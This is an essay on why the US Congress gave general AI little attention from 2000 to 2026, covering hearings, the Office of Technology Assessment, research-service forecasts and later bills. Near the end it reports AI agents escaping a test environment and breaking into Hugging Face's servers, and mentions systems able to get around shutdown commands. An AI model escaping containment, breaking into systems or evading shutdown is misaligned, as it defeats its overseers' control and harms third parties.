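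The best-known account in political science of why governments take up some problems and neglect others is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon separated three things that tend to develop independently: a problem that officials recognise, a worked-out proposal, and political conditions that favour action. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and advocates who have a proposal ready can use it.

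According to Kingdon, officials often notice a problem because of a crisis, or because an indicator such as a death rate gets worse. General AI had neither before 2023. Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked Congress for an indicator in 2016 and again in 2018, when he wanted the government to measure progress in AI. Congress didn't order such a measure.

Sherman attached his 2003 clause to a nanotechnology bill that both parties wanted, and Peters and Portman put their text into the annual defence bill. Both bills were already advancing for other reasons, and the additions were modest enough to pass with them.

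### Forecasts, jokes and competing subjects

Distant forecasts seem to explain why so little followed the hearings of 2017 and 2018. Edward Felten, Dario Gil and GAO's Tim Persons all told members that general AI was a long way off, and the members soon moved on.

The distant forecasts explain why nobody proposed to regulate general AI, but not why Congress never paid anyone to track it. In the 2003 case, most of the witnesses thought superhuman intelligence was decades away, and Congress still passed a clause about it. The 2022 Act even covers supervolcanoes, which may not erupt for thousands of years. Congress will evidently act on remote dangers if doing so takes little money or effort. A nearer forecast didn't prompt much response either. When Brockman said that AGI within five years was possible, only Lipinski asked why his view differed from GAO's.

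Film references did some harm, mostly in the press, where reporters treated Cruz's question about Skynet as a joke, but they do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Peters's written question to IBM mentioned no films and got a detailed reply, but nothing came of it. Sherman told the House in 2003 that a new intelligence might keep people as pets, and Congress still passed his clause that November.

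Jobs, bias, privacy and China took up most of the time at the hearings of 2016 to 2019. With five minutes each, members had to choose a subject, and most chose one their constituents had already heard of. But the time Congress gave to AI was also growing quickly. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2021 that AI was mentioned at no more than nine events a year in the Congressional Record from 2011 to 2016, and at 129 in 2020. Committees held hearings on facial recognition, deepfakes, financial services and contact tracing for COVID-19. At least four laws from 2019 to 2021 dealt with AI, including one to support research on deepfakes.

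Congress made at least fourteen times as much room for AI, and general AI got one clause about advice. The other subjects had advantages besides timing. Someone whose face appears in a fake video can testify about it, and a bill can define a deepfake. Competition for time also can't explain why Sherman got no reply in 2000, when hardly anyone in Congress was talking about AI of any kind.

### Requests, and the three cases of Gary Peters

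Five of the nine rows in the table contain no request, and none of those five led to a law. Two of the other four did. This difference is partly true by definition, since a question cannot become a law. A fairer test is whether anybody later turned a question into a proposal. Cruz, who chaired a subcommittee in 2016, and Comstock, who had a suitable bill in 2018, both had good opportunities to do this, but neither seems to have done so.

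Specific requests, such as Sherman's commission, his 5 per cent share and the committee in the 2017 bill, were not enough. The share would have cost money, and the commission and committee each needed Congress to pass a separate bill. Congress accepted a similar committee three years later as part of a large defence bill.

Gary Peters's three cases are a useful comparison because his interest and ability were presumably much the same in each. He asked questions twice in 2017 and introduced a bill in 2022. The bill was the only one of the three that proposed government action and the only one that changed the law.

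By 2022, however, Peters also chaired the committee that would consider his bill, so the request was not the only difference. The bill didn't mention AI either. It became law, and was the most successful of the three partly because it was the least explicit. His questions in 2017 came closer to the idea of losing control of a machine, but there is no sign that he ever publicly connected them to the law.

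### No committee, few advocates and many departures

Peters raised his three cases in three Senate committees, on armed services, commerce and homeland security. Sherman and Comstock raised theirs in the House Science Committee, which dealt with superhuman AI twice in 15 years. None of the members who spoke about AGI there in 2018 mentioned the clause the committee had approved in 2003. A committee with clear responsibility for the subject might have kept staff who remembered it.

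The agencies that advise Congress had the same gap. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress had commissioned to study its technical advice, found that no agency expressly claimed responsibility for "horizon scanning", which means producing short reports on developments that might arise and when. It also found that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015.

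Associations representing universities and technology companies asked Congress for research money, as did the 2016 witnesses. The people most worried about superhuman AI worked at a few small nonprofits, which don't seem to have pressed for action in any of the cases. OpenAI did press for action, but only for measurement and some coordination.

The issue lacked an owner and organised pressure in every case. That can help explain why Congress did so little overall, but because it was always true, it can't explain why Sherman's amendment succeeded and his commission failed.

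Departures only partly explain why so little followed. Comstock lost her seat in 2018, Delaney and Elizabeth Esty left the House at about the same time, and Portman retired in January 2023. Cruz stayed but came to talk about AI mainly as a race with China. But Sherman has been in the House throughout, and Peters and Todd Young, a sponsor of the 2017 bill, also stayed. Sherman repeated his speech for 16 years after 2003, but this achieved less than his one amendment.

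### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had an agency that might have followed general AI. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was created in 1972 to give Congress early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. Nextgov's *Bid to revive Capitol Hill tech office fails* (2018) reports that at its peak the OTA had 140 staff and a budget of $20 million.

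A Republican Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Critics said that the office was slow, that some of its reports were biased, and above all that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, who was in Congress at the time, said in an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Casten (2019) that many Republicans thought the office was no longer unbiased. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could bring the office back largely by funding it again and appointing a new board.

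Bill Foster made the case for doing so at the end of the June 2018 hearing on general AI. He praised GAO for bringing in good experts, but said Congress needed "more bandwidth" than a single meeting whose results arrived a year later. He remembered OTA giving Congress immediate advice on all sorts of technical issues. He then asked whether any witness thought Congress had enough technical capacity to deal with issues like AI.

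The hearing transcript records almost no response. Persons had said only "So" when Randy Weber, the Republican chairing the hearing, said "I can answer that." Foster then answered his own question, calling the shortage a huge problem and saying that cuts to congressional staff and their pay had made it worse. The witnesses had little chance to defend Congress's existing capacity, and none did. Persons would have been in an awkward position anyway, because GAO had taken over some of OTA's work.

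Foster thought that year-old opinions about AI were already dated, but OTA's reports generally took 18 months or longer. A revived office would have been no quicker than GAO if it had worked in the old way. His case for having experts permanently on hand was stronger, because a member could have asked them about Brockman's figures the next morning.

Foster also said that supporters were getting closer every year, and the votes bear him out.

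| Year | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Amendment for $2.5 million | House rejected it, 248 to 164 |
| June 2018 | Amendment for $2.5 million | House rejected it, 217 to 195 |
| 2019 | $6 million in a House spending bill | House passed it, but the final law left it out |
| October 2026 | Bill for a new Congressional Office of Technology | Introduced |

Rush Holt of New Jersey, a physicist like Foster, proposed the first of these amendments, as E&E News' *Can tech-minded lawmakers reverse 'science lobotomy'?* recounts. The second failed without a floor debate 18 days before Foster spoke. Only 15 Republicans voted for it, and Will Hurd, a Texas Republican who chaired a subcommittee on information technology, voted against it.

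Several members who took an interest in general AI also wanted OTA back. Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) lists Delaney and Esty among the sponsors of the June amendment. Both had also signed Foster's resolution that April, *H. Res. 849* (2018), as had Jerry McNerney, the only member who asked Brockman how to measure progress in AI. But they did not present OTA as an answer to general AI. When Foster and Mark Takano of California asked for OTA funding in 2019, their examples were self-driving cars and face recognition, according to ASME's *House Moves to Re-establish Office of Technology Assessment After 24 Year Hiatus*.

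Congress chose to strengthen the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to as many as 140, the size of the Office of Technology Assessment at its peak. There is no sign that any member asked GAO for a study of when general AI might arrive.

Takano, Foster and three colleagues introduced the latest bill on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Foster argued that members needed "forward-looking" advice because AI was rapidly reshaping the future. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which would address the old complaint about speed. The bill specifies no funding,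 and Congress had about two months left to pass it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that the difficulty is getting members to bring their questions to such an office. The 2018 hearing supports this, since the experts were in the room but only Lipinski asked them why they disagreed about AGI.

### What the Congressional Research Service said about general AI

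Congress did have one source of written advice on the subject, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which has about 600 staff and writes background reports for every member. Its *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is a two-page introduction of the kind an aide might read before a hearing. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) is much longer and deals mostly with military uses and competition with China. CRS analysts returned to the subject in the general report of May 2021 and in the *Defense Primer* (2024).

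| Date | On general AI |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | "unlikely to occur for decades, according to most analysts" |
| April 2018 | Experts "generally agree" that it is "many decades" away |
| May 2021 | Most analysts think it unlikely "for a decade or longer" |
| November 2024 | Does not exist yet and may never exist |

Comstock's staff had probably read the 2017 overview. At a hearing in June 2018, she defined AGI in exactly the same words, as "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks", and gave the same forecast, that it was decades away.

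A careful member who compared this forecast with those of GAO, IBM and the national security commission would have found that they all agreed, but the forecasts were not necessarily independent. GAO cited "some observers", the 2017 overview cited "most analysts", and the commission's draft cited nobody. Some may have just repeated what everyone else said.

By 2021 the forecast was noticeably shorter, since "a decade or longer" allows for general AI in the early 2030s. The change was easy to miss because it took up half a sentence in a report of more than 40 pages, with no comment on the earlier figure. The 2021 report added that some researchers expected to reach general AI by gradually improving existing methods, while others thought it would need a breakthrough. If the first group is right, there might be no obvious moment for policymakers to start worrying.

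These reports gave members a rough date but no probability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, published in 2017 by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers on when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, which fits "many decades" well, and a 10 per cent chance within nine years, or by about 2025. A member who heard only about the decades would have missed the 10 per cent chance, which mattered most in deciding whether to prepare.

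### The case for waiting

There is a good argument that Congress was right to leave the subject alone. The median forecast was that human-level machines were 45 years away, and researchers had been predicting them too early since the 1950s, as Brockman reminded the Senate. AI products already on sale were making mistakes that hurt people, and a committee could address those mistakes.

Nobody in 2017 knew what a general AI would look like, and the only detailed definition before Congress was a poor basis for a law. Early rules might also have slowed useful research. If Felten was right that sensible policies for existing AI were also the best preparation for general AI, Congress lost little by dealing with current problems first.

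These are strong reasons not to have regulated general AI in 2017, but much weaker reasons not to have measured it. Waiting makes sense when it brings better information, but somebody has to collect that information. Brockman's proposal would have restricted nobody and need not have been expensive. The House had just refused to spend $2.5 million on an office that could have done the work, and a yearly survey asking researchers for probability estimates would have cost even less.

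People insure their houses against fire even though the chance of one is much lower than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of general AI by about 2025 justified at least a small office, even if general AI turned out not to arrive by then.

### How the forecasts have aged

| Witness | Date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | November 2016 | 10 to 100 years | The first ten years have just passed |
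| Edward Felten | December 2017 | Focus on narrow AI for at least a decade | One year left, and members are already debating superintelligence |
| Dario Gil | December 2017 | "Decades away at best" | Correct only if there is no general AI before about 2037 |
| Tim Persons | June 2018 | Not for decades, if at all | Correct only if there is none before about 2038 |
| Greg Brockman | June 2018 | Cannot rule it out within five years | It did not arrive by June 2023, but ChatGPT did |

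People still disagree about whether general AI exists. OpenAI's president thinks the company's Astra model might qualify. Brockman's 2018 definition required outperforming people at most economically valuable work. One way to check Astra's claim against it is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for its newest model 13 months later. That is still less than "most", and freelance computer work is only part of the economy, but anyone who has seen those two numbers would need a good argument to call the threshold decades away.

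Some leading researchers now expect general AI soon. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg, another founder, provisionally puts the chance of a minimal version before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both work for a company that is trying to build it, so they have unusual knowledge of the subject but also an interest in the answer.

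Others expect a longer wait. In a November debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. If progress is that slow, Gil and Persons may still turn out to be right about the date.

Felten's remark that there was "no clear technical path" has held up less well. Six months later, Brockman described to the House the approach that produced today's models, which was to train neural networks on more data with far more computing power. In fairness to Felten, the path was not clear at the time, because nobody knew how far that approach would go. But members took such remarks to mean that there was nothing to watch yet.

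### What changed after ChatGPT

ChatGPT created an opportunity for AI policy, but members didn't immediately use it to address superhuman AI. Don Beyer of Virginia, who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said in February 2023 that "we've all been stunned". Goba (2023), in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*, found the House's AI caucus mostly concerned with data privacy, cheating at school and exports to China. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, planned a bill for a commission on regulating AI "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about".

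Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Goba that he spent a surprising amount of time persuading colleagues that the biggest risk was not "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". He meant to show that the fear was silly, but if he had to keep arguing against it, quite a few of his colleagues must have had it. Hardly any of them had expressed it at a hearing.

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. The conversation had turned to jobs in 2016 and 2018 as well. But Altman also asked for a government agency to license the most capable models, a far more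 concrete proposal than Cruz's witnesses had offered.

Two years later, competition with China no longer kept members from discussing loss of control. In June 2025, members of the House select committee on China discussed rogue AI at a hearing on AI. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an advanced system that the whole world would then have to deal with.

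By April 2026 the worry had spread to members with no particular record on the subject. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, also describes questions about chatbots, pornography and energy use, so the worry still had to compete with other topics for members' time.

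Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, was one of the panellists. In 2017 a witness from that think tank had told the Senate that general AI would exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future. Atkinson still didn't think AI was "going to kill us", but he wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research".

Something close to the crisis in Kingdon's account happened in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar break-ins by their own systems. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led House colleagues in calling for a hearing with the companies' executives, and in September he and Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

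Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes the bill, which would outlaw AI systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as getting around a command to shut down. A system with such abilities would be banned even if it were not superhuman. A federal committee would enforce the ban and seek similar bans abroad. The government could dissolve a company that broke the law and send its leaders to prison for up to 20 years.

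Some of the old obstacles had gone by then. Leading researchers no longer agreed that general AI was decades away, and members could point to an actual, though limited, loss of control. The bill's request was very specific. The subject also had organised advocates, including the AI Policy Network, whose president of government affairs spoke at the April roundtable.

Other obstacles remained. Cruz was still talking about killer robots, and jobs, privacy and China still filled much of the time. Congress had discussed losing control of AI in a Judiciary subcommittee, a committee on China and an Oversight subcommittee, so no one committee was clearly responsible for the subject. Members discussed it anyway, so jokes, competing topics and the lack of a responsible committee were probably not the main reasons for the silence before 2023.

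Sanders and Casar played no part in the earlier cases, and their bill draws little on those efforts. It goes much further than anything Sherman or Peters proposed. The measures that Sherman and Peters got through cost almost nothing and passed as part of popular legislation, whereas a ban would stop some of the country's largest companies from pursuing their main goal. Gizmodo called the bill's passage under the current administration a long shot, "to put it very mildly".
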